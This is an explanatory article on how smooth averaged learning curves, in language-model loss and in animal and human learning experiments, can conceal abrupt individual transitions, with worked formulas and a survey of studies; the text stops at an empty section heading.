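# What smooth aggregate loss curves hide about abrupt capability acquisition

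## Learning curves, loss and what counts as abrupt

A learning curve is a graph of how well a learner performs against how much practice it has had. Psychologists have drawn such curves for rats, telegraph operators and students since the nineteenth century, and engineers now draw them for artificial neural networks. Most published curves are averages. The curve of a language model, a neural network that predicts text, usually shows its mean error over a large number of small predictions, and that mean tends to fall smoothly during training. A mean can fall smoothly even if every part of it jumps, so a smooth curve does not by itself show that the model acquired each ability smoothly. How often abilities arrive in jumps beneath a smooth average is an empirical question, and interpreting the evidence requires exact definitions of "loss", "average" and "abrupt".

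The learning curve is older than machine learning. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) traces it from Hermann Ebbinghaus's measurements of forgetting in 1885 to the engineer T. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that each doubling of an aircraft factory's cumulative output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. Today's curves for language models have much the same form, with the amount of text replacing the number of aircraft.

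Inferring a model's abilities from its average error has recently come to matter in practice. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the average error of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that AI developers should adopt this measure to inform shared safety standards. An article on the Chinese news site DoNews, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), listed the abilities that went with each level. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason effectively in written steps. Large advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model solved mathematical problems that had long been open. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's retort that nobody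 had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The list also does not show whether each ability developed gradually between one model and the next or appeared all at once.

### How the loss is computed

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the words "The cat sat on the", a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives "mat" a probability of 0.25, and the text continues with "mat". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which here is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The loss would be 4.61 at a probability of 0.01, 0.11 at 0.9, and zero at 1.

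Researchers average the loss over all tokens in a body of text to get one figure for the whole model. Take four tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61, and the mean is 1.70. If the model learns to predict the last token, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the mean drops to 0.57. In a text of a million tokens, the same change would lower the mean by only 0.0000045, too little to see on a graph.

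Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write the general rule as

L(a) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(a) + ℓ₂(a) + … + ℓ_N(a)]

where N is the number of tokens, ℓᵢ is the loss on token i, and a is the amount of training, data or model size. Plotted against a, L gives an aggregate curve: a learning curve averaged over many learners, examples, skills or training runs. Each ℓᵢ gives an individual curve, which belongs to one example. The curve of one animal, one skill or one training run is an individual curve in the same sense.

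Pachocki's measure, perplexity, is e raised to the power of the mean loss, so "log-perplexity" is the mean loss itself. A mean loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

The loss depends on the text used to measure it. Developers normally use held-out text, which the model did not see in training. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that such text is a mixture of domains, although developers commonly report one number for all of it. OpenAI's held-out text came from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. A model could therefore get much better at chemistry with little effect on that average. The loss also depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens, which Mowshowitz notes makes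 losses hard to compare across model families.

### Scaling laws, benchmarks, seeds and checkpoints

A scaling law is a formula that relates aggregate loss to model size, data or training compute. It is usually a power law, L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E, where a is the quantity being scaled, E is a floor that loss cannot get below however large a becomes, k sets the height of the curve above that floor, and α sets how fast the curve descends. With α = 0.1, each tenfold increase in a removes about a fifth of the loss that remains above the floor. Novikov describes the exponents as stable over five to six orders of magnitude, and this regularity leads people to treat progress in general as predictable. Outside that setting, Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed the evidence in *The Shape of Learning Curves* and found shapes too diverse for any universal model to fit, including curves on which more data makes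 performance worse.

Even a learning curve that follows a perfect power law reveals little about the learner. Novikov shows that three different mechanisms produce curves of indistinguishable shape, and concludes that nobody can infer a learning system's internal structure from its curve.

The vertical axis of a learning curve commonly shows either loss or the score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark score is also an average, usually the percentage of questions the model gets right.

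A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, and testing a series of checkpoints shows how the model changed. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. By comparing runs that differ only in their seed, researchers can check whether a sudden change recurs when training starts again, which psychologists cannot do with a single animal. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) followed a million tokens through five runs and found that the loss on single tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and that these changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run.

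### Three horizontal axes

A claim that an ability appeared suddenly needs to specify the horizontal axis, because a change can be sudden on one axis and gradual on another. Three axes are in common use.

One way to plot a learning curve is over training steps. Each step is one update of the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. A curve over steps follows a single model through training. Wang and colleagues traced one for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) over 300 billion tokens of text.

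When a learning curve is plotted against data, each point is a separate model that has finished training. Wang and colleagues made 50 runs with a smaller model, on budgets from 1 billion to 35 billion tokens. Plotting against steps is different, even though a model reads more text with every step. Developers usually plan a run's schedule in advance, with smaller updates towards the end, so a model halfway through a long run differs from one that has finished a run half as long. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, draw the distinction differently. Their "iteration" curve shows how much a learner can extract from a fixed set of examples, while their "observation" curve shows what happens as the set grows.

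Model size is the third axis, and each point along it is a separate model that has finished training. Wang and colleagues trained 60 models, from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each on 10 billion tokens. A jump between two neighbouring sizes would mean that the larger model had the ability at the end of training and the smaller one did not. The larger model may still have acquired it gradually, over most of its training. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) gives examples of single tokens whose loss falls abruptly with model size and others whose loss falls smoothly, but neither kind of curve shows how quickly any one model learned.

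News reports tend to use a different axis, the calendar. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. Successive releases can differ in size, data and method at once, so the change in slope is evidence of faster progress from one release to the next, but not of sudden learning within any of the 13 training runs.

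The step axis can also mislead because steps differ in how much they change the weights. If the training algorithm makes larger updates for a while, a gradual change will look compressed. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tests whether this explains an abrupt fall in a language model's loss at the point where the model acquires syntax. The paper replots the fall against the overall magnitude of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of the path they travelled. The fall was also abrupt on each of these scales, so a burst of large updates does not explain it.

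### Absolute and relative width

Suppose that an individual curve moves from one level to another. Its transition time is the point at which half the change is complete. Its transition width is the distance between the points at which 10% and 90% are complete. For a smooth S-shaped curve both have simple formulas. Wang and colleagues fit the loss of each token with

ℓ(a) = ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

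The loss drops by Δ to ℓ_after, with transition time τ and sharpness λ. The transition width, measured from 10% to 90% of the drop, is 2 ln 9/λ, or about 4.4/λ, because the logistic function σ(z) reaches 10% at z = −ln 9 and 90% at z = ln 9. Wang and colleagues use the S-shaped curve only as a convenient approximation. Real token losses are noisy and sometimes go back up.

The absolute width of a change is measured in steps, and its relative width is that number divided by the transition time. Ranking the same changes by absolute and by relative width can give opposite orders. Suppose that in a run of 120,000 steps, one skill develops between steps 90,000 and 110,000 and another between steps 100 and 1,000, each with its transition time midway. The first change has the larger absolute width, at 20,000 steps compared with 900, but the smaller relative width, at 0.2 compared with about 1.6.

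| | Steps 90,000 to 110,000 | Steps 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute width | 20,000 steps | 900 steps |
| Relative width | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Share of a linear axis from 0 to 120,000 | 17% | 0.75% |
| Share of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 120,000 | 1.7% | 20% |

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the stretch from 100 to 1,000 takes up as much room as the stretch from 10,000 to 100,000. The late change spans a ratio of only 1.22, so it looks nearly vertical. On a linear axis, the late change is a long slope and the early change looks nearly vertical.

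Whether the absolute or the relative width matters more depends on how the measurements are spaced. For engineers watching a run in progress, the absolute width matters. If they save a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, three will fall strictly inside the late change, and they can watch it happen. A researcher who tests the model only at steps that are powers of two will have checkpoints at 65,536 and 131,072 in a longer run, and will find the skill absent at the first and complete at the second. Model families also usually grow by multiples, so the relative width largely determines whether an ability seems to appear suddenly as model size increases. Neither width has a natural cut-off below which a change becomes "abrupt", so a claim of abruptness should include an axis, a unit and a number.

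Some methods date a change without measuring its width. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, locate what they call a breakthrough at the time t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)], where f is the measured quantity and Δ is here a chosen interval of training. For a rising score, this is when improvement speeds up most. In the late change above, with an interval of 10,000 steps, the formula gives step 90,000. It would also return a step for a curve that barely bends, so it needs a separate check that the change was fast.

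### Performance and what has been learned

All of these widths describe a measurement, and what the learner knows may change at a different time or speed. In *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022), mice learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. They improved slowly and at very different rates on ordinary trials, where water was available. The experimenters also mixed in a few trials without water. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on these trials than on ordinary ones, and they reached that level quickly and at a similar pace. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the mice learned the rule quickly but came to act on it slowly, perhaps because thirst or exploration interfered. The test without water also measures knowledge indirectly, through licking, but it is hard to see how the mice could have passed it without knowing the rule.

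A coarse measure can cause a similar delay. When the experimenters recorded how long a mouse waited before it licked, instead of only whether it licked, they saw signs of learning much earlier. A coarse measure can also make gradual improvement look abrupt. Novikov notes that if a tester sets an arbitrary error level and marks each action right or wrong, a steadily slowing improvement can appear as an S-shaped curve. Some researchers suspect that the same thing happens with emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear without warning in larger ones.

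A language model can become much more capable while its loss stays nearly flat. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then train it further by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage. Figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, support this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149.

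Benchmarks measure ability more directly than loss does, though they have a similar weakness. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) says they are meant to measure both task performance and underlying knowledge, but finds that simple statistics of word overlap between the training text and the benchmark reliably predict the scores. Changing the mix of training text may therefore change a model's score without a matching change in its general skill.

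### What an average may run over

Five kinds of averaging recur in the literature, and one published curve may combine several of them.

- Over learners: the group curve for forty rats shows their mean score on each trial, however much they differ in speed.
- Over examples: a language model's loss pools tokens that the model learned early with tokens that it learned late or never.
- Over skills: a benchmark that mixes arithmetic, grammar and recall gives one score for abilities that may have arrived at different times.
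- Over runs: a researcher may train the same model with several seeds and plot only the mean, and Mohr and van Rijn build this step into their formal definition of a learning curve.
- Over blocks of time: an experimenter who reports one score per daily session erases any change that took place within the session.

Moore and Kuchibhotla attribute much of the belief that animals learn slowly to averaging over animals and sessions. Researchers normally align group learning curves at the first day of training, a date the experimenter chose. Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest aligning them instead at the trial on which each animal first reached a set level of performance, so that the average keeps the fast rise that the individuals share. But in noisy data, an animal's first trial at that level is partly due to luck, so this alignment can make the rise look steeper than it was.

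## How averaging turns steps into a smooth curve

Suppose that each learner in a group knows nothing until one particular trial and everything from that trial on. Score a learner 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards. The group's mean score on trial t is then the number of learners who have already switched, divided by the size of the group:

A(t) = (number of learners with Tᵢ ≤ t) / N = F(t)

Here Tᵢ is the transition time of learner i, N is the number of learners, and F is the cumulative distribution of the transition times, meaning the share of them at or before t. Over any stretch of training, the aggregate curve rises by the share of learners who switch during that stretch. Its steepness therefore depends on how many learners switch at about the same time. It doesn't depend on how quickly each learner switches, because every learner here switches within a single trial.

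Take ten learners who switch on trials 3, 5, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17, 22 and 31.

| Trial | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners who have switched | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A line through these points climbs steadily for 15 trials and then levels off, much like a textbook learning curve. Its transition width, from 10% to 90%, is 19 trials (trial 3 to trial 22), although each learner made the transition within one trial. A careful reader could still see jumps of 0.1 in the full record of ten learners, but with 10,000 learners each jump would be 0.0001 and the curve would look smooth.

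### From transition times to the shape of the curve

The simplest assumption about when learners switch is that a learner who has not yet done so has the same probability p of switching on every trial. The share who have not switched after t trials is then (1 − p)^t, so

A(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^t = 1 − exp(−kt), where k = −ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.05, the mean score is 0.40 after 10 trials, 0.64 after 20 and 0.92 after 50. The curve rises fastest at the start and slows from then on.

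Psychologists have used exactly this formula since the 1950s to describe gradual learning. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, sets out the standard rule for how an animal comes to associate a signal with food. On each trial the strength of the association, V, grows by a fixed fraction of the distance to its maximum, λ:

ΔV = k(λ − V)

Adding up these increments gives V(t) = λ[1 − exp(−kt)]. So a single learner who closes 5% of the remaining gap on each trial traces the same curve as the average of a group in which 5% of the remaining learners switch on each trial. Harris trained 23 rats for 18 days with a light or a sound that preceded a food pellet, and an exponential curve accounted for 99% of the variance in the group's daily averages. Harris points out that such a fit would be expected whether each rat learned gradually or abruptly, and only the records of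 individual rats could distinguish the two.

Other spreads of transition times give other curves.

| Transition times | Aggregate curve |
|---|---|
| All identical | One step |
| Evenly spread from 0 to M | A straight line, t/M, and then flat |
| Clustered around a middle value | An S-shape |
| In two separate clusters | Two rises with a plateau between them |
| Constant chance of switching per trial | 1 − exp(−kt) |
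| Heavy-tailed | 1 − (1 + bt)^(−a), so errors fall as a power law |

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few learners take far longer than most. With a = b = 1, 10% of learners have still not switched after trial 9, 1% after trial 99 and 0.1% after trial 999. If the chance of switching were the same on every trial and 10% still remained after trial 9, only 1% would remain after trial 18 and 0.1% after trial 27. Steps with heavy-tailed transition times may be one source of the power laws in language-model loss.

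### Unequal heights and finite widths

Real steps differ in height. If learner i gains hᵢ at its transition time, the average becomes

A(t) = (1/N) × [sum of hᵢ over all learners with Tᵢ ≤ t]

and its shape now depends on heights as well as times. Suppose one learner acquires ten skills at equal intervals, on trials 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the skills are worth 10 points, 9 points and so on down to 1. By trial 50 the learner has 40 of the 55 points, or 73%. Had all the skills been worth the same, the figure would have been 50%. The slowdown comes entirely from the shrinking value of the skills, since they keep arriving at the same pace. Some steps also go down, as the losses on single tokens sometimes go back up during training, and a flat stretch of an aggregate curve can contain gains and setbacks that cancel out.

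Most real changes also take some time. Let g(u) be the score of a learner u trials after its transition time (u is negative before it), and assume for now that all learners share the same g. Let f(s) be the density of transition times, meaning the share of learners per trial who switch around trial s. For a large group,

A(t) = ∫ g(t − s) f(s) ds, and the rate of change is A′(t) = ∫ g′(t − s) f(s) ds

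Mathematicians call the integral for A′ a convolution. The function g′ is one learner's burst of improvement, and the integral adds up copies of that burst, one for each transition time. A convenient property of convolutions is that variances add:

(spread of the group's improvement)² = (spread of one burst)² + (spread of transition times)²

where each spread is a standard deviation. Say that each burst has a spread of 2 trials and the transition times have a spread of 20. The group's improvement then has a spread of √404, or 20.1 trials. If every learner jumped instantly it would be 20.0, and nobody could see the difference in ordinary data.

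Swapping the two functions in a convolution doesn't change the result, so a group of learners who each change within a few trials, but at widely scattered times, can have exactly the same aggregate curve as a group who each change slowly and at nearly the same time.

*Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter on cognitive modelling, illustrates the scattered case with 100 simulated learners and 120 trials. All the learners start at chance, 50% correct, and begin to improve at different trials, with a spread of 20 trials between learners. One starts improving almost immediately and another after 80 trials. Once a learner starts, it improves by a nearly constant amount per trial. The average rises from the first trial in a smooth curve that matches no individual learner's. The simulation is modelled on an experiment Hayes published in 1953, in which rats learned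 to tell a bright stimulus from a dark one, and its results look almost identical to the rats' results.

Any curve that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling is the cumulative distribution of some set of transition times, so a population of sudden learners could produce it as their average. A population of gradual learners could also produce it if each learner followed the curve itself. A smooth average is therefore no better evidence of hidden jumps than of gradual learning.

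Scoring every learner on a single trial does not distinguish sudden learners from gradual ones. Where the curve is at 0.7, about seven in ten learners will answer correctly in either population. Telling the populations apart requires following the same learners over several trials. Sudden learners will be consistently right or consistently wrong, while each gradual learner will be right about 70% of the time.

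A steep aggregate curve is more informative than a smooth one. Variances cannot be negative, so one learner's burst cannot be more spread out than the group's improvement. The same holds on average when learners differ in g, as long as they all gain the same amount and none gets worse at any point. If the average jumps, most learners must have jumped too, at about the same time.

### Which functions keep their form

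Psychologists worked out much of this in the 1950s. Sidman warned in 1952 that a function fitted to group means may not describe any member of the group, Hayes published the rat experiment the next year, and Estes gave a general rule in 1956 for when averaging is safe. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* quotes the rule, which requires each parameter to either stand alone or multiply a quantity that depends only on the horizontal axis. Quadratic curves and y = a log x both meet this requirement. For example, if learner i follows aᵢ + bᵢx + cᵢx², the group average follows a quadratic whose three parameters are the means of the individual ones.

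Some functions keep their form under averaging, but the average curve's parameters are not simple means of the individual parameters. Suppose two learners follow y = log(cx), one with c = 1 and the other with c = 100. Because log(cx) = log c + log x, their average is log(10x). The group's c is 10, the geometric mean of 1 and 100, while the ordinary mean is 50.5. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (Murre, 2023) gives a general proof that logarithmic functions keep their shape in a similar way.

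Averaging exponential curves with different learning rates gives a curve that is not exponential, because the rate is in the exponent. If one learner's errors fall as exp(−0.5t) and another's as exp(−0.05t), the fast learner eliminates 92% of its remaining errors every five trials and the slow learner 22%. Their average error falls by 57% in the first five trials, 29% in the next five and 23% in the five after that, so learning appears to slow down even though each learner's rate is constant. After ten trials, 31% of the errors remain on average, whereas an exponential with the mean rate of 0.275 would leave 6%.

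In the extreme case of steps, the transition time T appears only in the condition t ≥ T, and averaging steps with different transition times can produce any rising curve.

The rule's weakness is that it requires knowing the individual function, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out. It is most useful for comparing specific candidates. If a theory holds that every learner follows a quadratic, a group mean that is clearly not quadratic refutes the theory, even without individual records. But a group mean that is not exponential does not refute a theory that every learner follows an exponential.

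### The power law of practice

Psychologists took a long time to absorb this warning. People get faster at almost any task with practice, by large amounts at first and then by less and less, and the dispute has been over which formula describes the decline in response time. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, write the two main candidates as

power: α + βn^(−r)  exponential: α + βe^(−rn)

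where n is the number of practice trials, α the best time the person can reach, β the amount there is to gain and r the learning rate. The formulas look similar on a graph but imply different things about the learner. Under the exponential, each trial removes the same fraction, r, of the improvement still available. Under the power law the fraction is r/n, so the hundredth trial is only a tenth as effective in this sense as the tenth. A power law therefore suggests that something in the ability to learn becomes depleted, for example because fast learning processes finish early and leave only slow ones.

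In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom compared power and exponential functions on 15 sets of data, each averaged over participants, and the power function fitted better in all 15. Researchers came to expect theories of skill to reproduce this "power law of practice", including ACT-R and SOAR, two widely used computer models of human thinking. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reanalyzed 17 data sets, fitting the curves separately for each participant and condition. The exponential function fitted better in most cases, and they proposed abandoning the power law.

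Averaging can explain the discrepancy. Evans and colleagues write that everybody contributes to the group's improvement early in practice, but later only the slow learners do. The group's relative learning rate therefore appears to keep falling, even if each member's rate is constant.

Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, turned this explanation into a proof. They assume that each learner's probability of error falls as e^(−μt) and that the rate μ varies between learners. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a shape parameter a and a scale parameter b, then the average error of a large group is

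(1 + bt)^(−a)

which is a power function of shifted time. It is also the heavy-tailed formula in the table of transition times above, and the match is no accident. The quantity e^(−μt) can equally be the probability that a learner with a constant chance of switching has not yet switched. Sudden learners who differ in that chance therefore produce a heavy-tailed spread of transition times, with no need for any one learner to be unusual in kind.

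Murre and Chessa show that no distribution of rates other than the gamma gives exactly this curve, and that averaging preserves the exponential form only if all the rates are identical. Several other distributions come close to a power law after enough practice. For rates spread evenly between 0 and b, the average is

(1/b) ∫₀ᵇ e^(−μt) dμ = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (bt)

which soon becomes indistinguishable from 1/(bt). Rates that follow half of a bell curve, with its peak at zero, also lead to a curve proportional to 1/t. These populations of learners look nothing alike, yet their averages differ visibly only at the beginning. Nor does the effect need a large sample. In simulated experiments with 20 learning episodes and gamma-distributed rates, the power function beat the exponential once there were more than a few participants.

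How far averaging accounts for the published power laws depends on how much learners differ, and above all on how many are very slow. All three of these distributions include learners with rates close to zero. If everyone instead learns at a rate of at least c, the average gains a factor of e^(−ct) and eventually falls exponentially. If the rates are nearly equal, the average is close to an exponential throughout. Murre and Chessa also note that sampling noise, which their proof leaves out, makes spurious power-law fits more likely, and that processes other than averaging can generate power laws. So the proof shows that a power law in group data is weak evidence of a power law in individuals, but it doesn't show that individuals follow exponentials.

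Murre's later paper adds that averaging power functions does not preserve their form either, and tends to produce power functions of log t. Since t^(−μ) = e^(−μ ln t), the results for exponentials apply with ln t in place of t, so gamma-distributed exponents give an average of (1 + b ln t)^(−a). This falls more slowly than any power law. A clean power law in a group average is therefore hard to explain as the average of individual power laws with widely different exponents.

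Taking the geometric mean of the learners' error rates preserves the shape of exponential curves, because the geometric mean of several exponentials is an exponential with the mean rate. Murre discusses the limits of this method. An obvious one is that it fails for steps, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The ten learners in the example at the start would appear to have mastered the task on trial 3, when nine of them had learned nothing.

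The effect of averaging also depends on what is averaged. Brown and Heathcote examined averaging both across and within participants in 2003, and Murre and Chessa report that wide variation in learning rates made spurious power-law fits more likely in their simulations. Averaging over blocks of trials within one person preserves the rate r of an exponential, because the mean of e^(−rn) over a block of fixed length is the same exponential multiplied by a constant. But it can make a step look like a ramp. If a person switches from 0 to 1 halfway through a block of 20 trials, the averages for the previous block, that block and the next one are 0, 0.5 and 1. This distortion is limited to one block, while averaging over people can stretch a jump across the entire experiment.

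The exponential has since needed repair too. Both formulas assume that improvement is fastest on the first trial, but some people make little progress at first and then speed up. Evans and colleagues added a delay parameter, here written d:

α + β(d + 1) / (d + e^(rn))

With d = 0, the delayed exponential is the ordinary exponential. With d = 100 and r = 0.1, 94% of the possible gain remains after 20 trials, half after 46 and 3% after 80. When d is large, the curve is almost the same S-shape that Wang and colleagues fit to the losses of single tokens. Evans and colleagues reanalysed the 17 experiments from 2000 and a further set of data, using a method that pools information across participants without averaging their curves. They also allowed for the possibility that the exponential had done better earlier only because it was the more flexible formula. The delayed exponential did best in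 a clear majority of the tasks.

A person whose learning curve is exponential may still not have learned gradually. Murre and Chessa point out that their argument also applies to the items that one person learns, such as the words of a foreign language, and even to the features that make up a single item. If each word has the same constant chance of being learned all at once on every trial, one student's score over a long list will follow 1 − exp(−kt), and the average for a class of such students with different rates will follow something like a power law. Both curves would be smooth even though each word was learned in a jump. Separating the data by person is not enough to find those jumps. *Power Steps to Perfection*, a Psychonomic Society article on practice in cognitive tasks, cautions that smooth curves often fit apparently stepped data as well as steps do, or better, and that only a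 very large number of observations can reveal a real step.

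## Sudden and gradual learning in individual animals

Psychologists were arguing about sudden learning in individual animals long before they worked out how averaging affects a learning curve. In 1932 Krechevsky reported that rats learning to tell two cues apart followed rules in the early trials, such as always turning left, rather than choosing at random. Krechevsky called these rules "hypotheses", and the rats dropped one for another until they found the right one. Spence replied in 1936 that each reward slightly strengthens an animal's tendency to approach whatever it has just approached, and each failure slightly weakens it. The habit of approaching the correct cue would then grow from the first trial, although a stronger habit of turning left could hide it for a while.

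A rat's score can jump under either account, so we can't tell from the score alone which is right. The accounts differ on what should happen if the experimenter swaps the correct and incorrect cues while the rat is still always turning left. If the rat has learned nothing about the cues so far, the swap shouldn't slow its learning. But if it has been building up a habit, it must first unlearn that habit. Spence published a test of this kind in 1945, and the swap slowed the rats' learning, as the habit account predicted.

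Krechevsky also insisted that valid information about behaviour could come only from studying individuals. Moore and Kuchibhotla recount that most researchers soon turned instead to studying larger groups of small animals and averaging the results.

### Finding a jump in one animal's record

In *The Learning Curve* (2004), Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam surveyed the records of individual animals from several kinds of conditioning experiment. They argued that the familiar gradual curve was an artefact of averaging over animals that had each changed abruptly.

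It is difficult to show whether a single animal learned suddenly or gradually because behaviour is so variable. Among the rats that Harris trained to expect food after a signal, the standard deviation of a rat's response rate across trials was typically half the rat's final rate. Averaging over blocks of trials would reduce this noise but would also make a sudden jump look more gradual.

Gallistel and colleagues used the cumulative record instead, a graph of the total number of responses so far against the number of trials. Its slope at any point is the current response rate. If an animal responds at a constant rate the record is roughly a straight line, and if the rate changes the line bends. Their algorithm for locating the bends works through the record one trial at a time:

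1. Draw a straight line from the start of the record to the current trial. This is the path the record would have taken at a constant rate.
2. Find the trial at which the record lies furthest from the line. That trial is the candidate change point.
3. Use a statistical test to compare the trials before the candidate with the trials after it.
4. If the evidence for a change exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, accept the change point and start again from there. If not, add the next trial and repeat.

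Suppose a pigeon does not peck for 10 trials and then pecks five times on each of the next 10, for a total of 50 pecks. A straight line from the start of the cumulative record to its end passes through 25 at trial 10, when the record is still at zero. The gap between the line and the record is largest there, so the algorithm correctly puts the change at trial 10.

Now suppose that the pigeon's rate climbs steadily from 0 to 10 pecks per trial over the same 20 trials. The record is a smooth upward curve, and it is again farthest from the straight line at trial 10. If the threshold is lenient enough, the algorithm reports a jump there, from an average of about 2.5 pecks to about 7.5, because it can only describe a record as a series of flat levels with jumps between them. The size of the first jump therefore helps distinguish sudden from gradual learning. An animal that learned in one jump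 should go straight to its final level, while the first jump reported for a steady climb will usually end well short of it.

Gallistel and colleagues also fitted each record with a Weibull function, which can take the form of a gradual curve or a step. In the version that Harris later used, the response rate on trial t is

R(t) = A × [1 − exp(−(t/L)^S)]

A is the asymptote, the level at which responding settles. L is the latency, which sets how many trials pass before the rise. S sets how abrupt the rise is. With S = 1, the function is the exponential of standard learning theory, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 times L. With S = 3 it takes 0.85 times L, and with S = 10 it takes 0.29 times L. Very large values of S give a step. S is estimated from the data, so the fit does not assume in advance that learning is gradual or abrupt.

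### Pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice

The largest set of records came from 105 pigeons. If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, a pigeon learns to peck the key, even though pecking does not produce the food. Untrained pigeons almost never peck such a key, so it is unusually easy to see when pecking begins. Between 22% and 56% of the birds, depending on the analysis, went from almost no pecking to nearly their final rate within one trial.

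The other records covered blinking in rabbits and rats, rats visiting a food hopper, rats in a plus-shaped maze and mice in a water maze. Gallistel and colleagues found abrupt, often step-like rises in these too. They found the learning curves at least as steep as the curves from detection experiments, where an observer's reports go from "nothing there" to "something there" over a narrow range of signal strengths. They suggested that a similar process might produce both. An animal would gather evidence that the signal predicts food, decide at some point that the evidence was good enough, and respond at full strength from then on.

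These results rule out slow growth in behaviour as a general law for individuals, but they do not fit a pure step very well either. Even in the analysis most favourable to a step, 44% of the pigeons took longer than one trial. The median pigeon's first level of responding was only 0.44 of its final rate, so most birds still had more than half of their rise left after the first jump. Performance also later dropped in 56 of the 105 pigeons, which no model of a single permanent switch would produce.

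The first level may be low because a pigeon learns in several jumps, or because it improves gradually after a sudden start and the algorithm divides that improvement into separate levels. The drops suggest that hunger and attention also affect pecking, since a bird that has learned to expect food may still peck less on days when it is less hungry or less attentive. Many of the individual curves began suddenly and then climbed irregularly, and only some were steps.

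### Rabbits that blink harder

Counting responses is a poor way to judge how strong each response is. In experiments on blinking, the experimenter can measure how far the eyelid moves. A rabbit hears a tone and, half a second later, receives a mild shock near the eye. After enough pairings, it begins to close the eye during the tone.

*Covariation of Alternative Measures of Responding in Rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) Eyeblink Conditioning* (Garcia, Mauk and colleagues, 2003) compared two ways of scoring this movement. The first counts a blink whenever the eyelid moves more than a fixed distance, commonly 0.5 mm. The second records the size of every movement, however small. Size can usually be measured only when the tone comes without the shock, because otherwise the reflex blink hides the end of the learned one. Garcia and colleagues therefore left out the shock on one training trial in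 nine.

The movements fell roughly into two clusters, one of tiny movements up to about 0.125 mm and one of movements of about 1 mm or more. The large movements also grew, so the response was not entirely all-or-none, as the two clusters might suggest. Garcia and colleagues lined up the data from the nine rabbits in their first experiment by the block of four test trials in which each rabbit first blinked. The average blink grew from 1.4 mm in that block to 5.0 mm five blocks later. In a second experiment, which measured the nictitating membrane (a rabbit's third eyelid) in 12 rabbits, the average rose from 2.2 to 4.0 mm over four blocks, but the rise was not statistically significant. The first blinks were thus between about a quarter and a half of their later size, not far from the pigeons' 0.44.

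Kehoe, one of the 2003 authors, addressed the question directly with Ludvig and colleagues in *Magnitude and Timing of Nictitating Membrane Movements During Classical Conditioning* (2008). They trained three groups of rabbits and presented the tone alone on 10%, 30% or 50% of trials, which gave them many more chances to measure the size of the movements. In each rabbit, the size rose continuously from trial to trial along an S-shaped curve. Averaging over rabbits can't explain this result, because each rabbit's movements were plotted separately. The timing of the blinks hardly changed during the experiment, so not every part of the response developed gradually.

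The two sets of results are in some tension, but they are compatible if large blinks become both larger and more frequent during training. A curve through such a record would rise smoothly, even though a single trial early in training would usually show either a clear blink or almost nothing. The probability of a blink would then change gradually in a rabbit whose response on each trial remained close to all-or-none.

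### Rats that take dozens of trials

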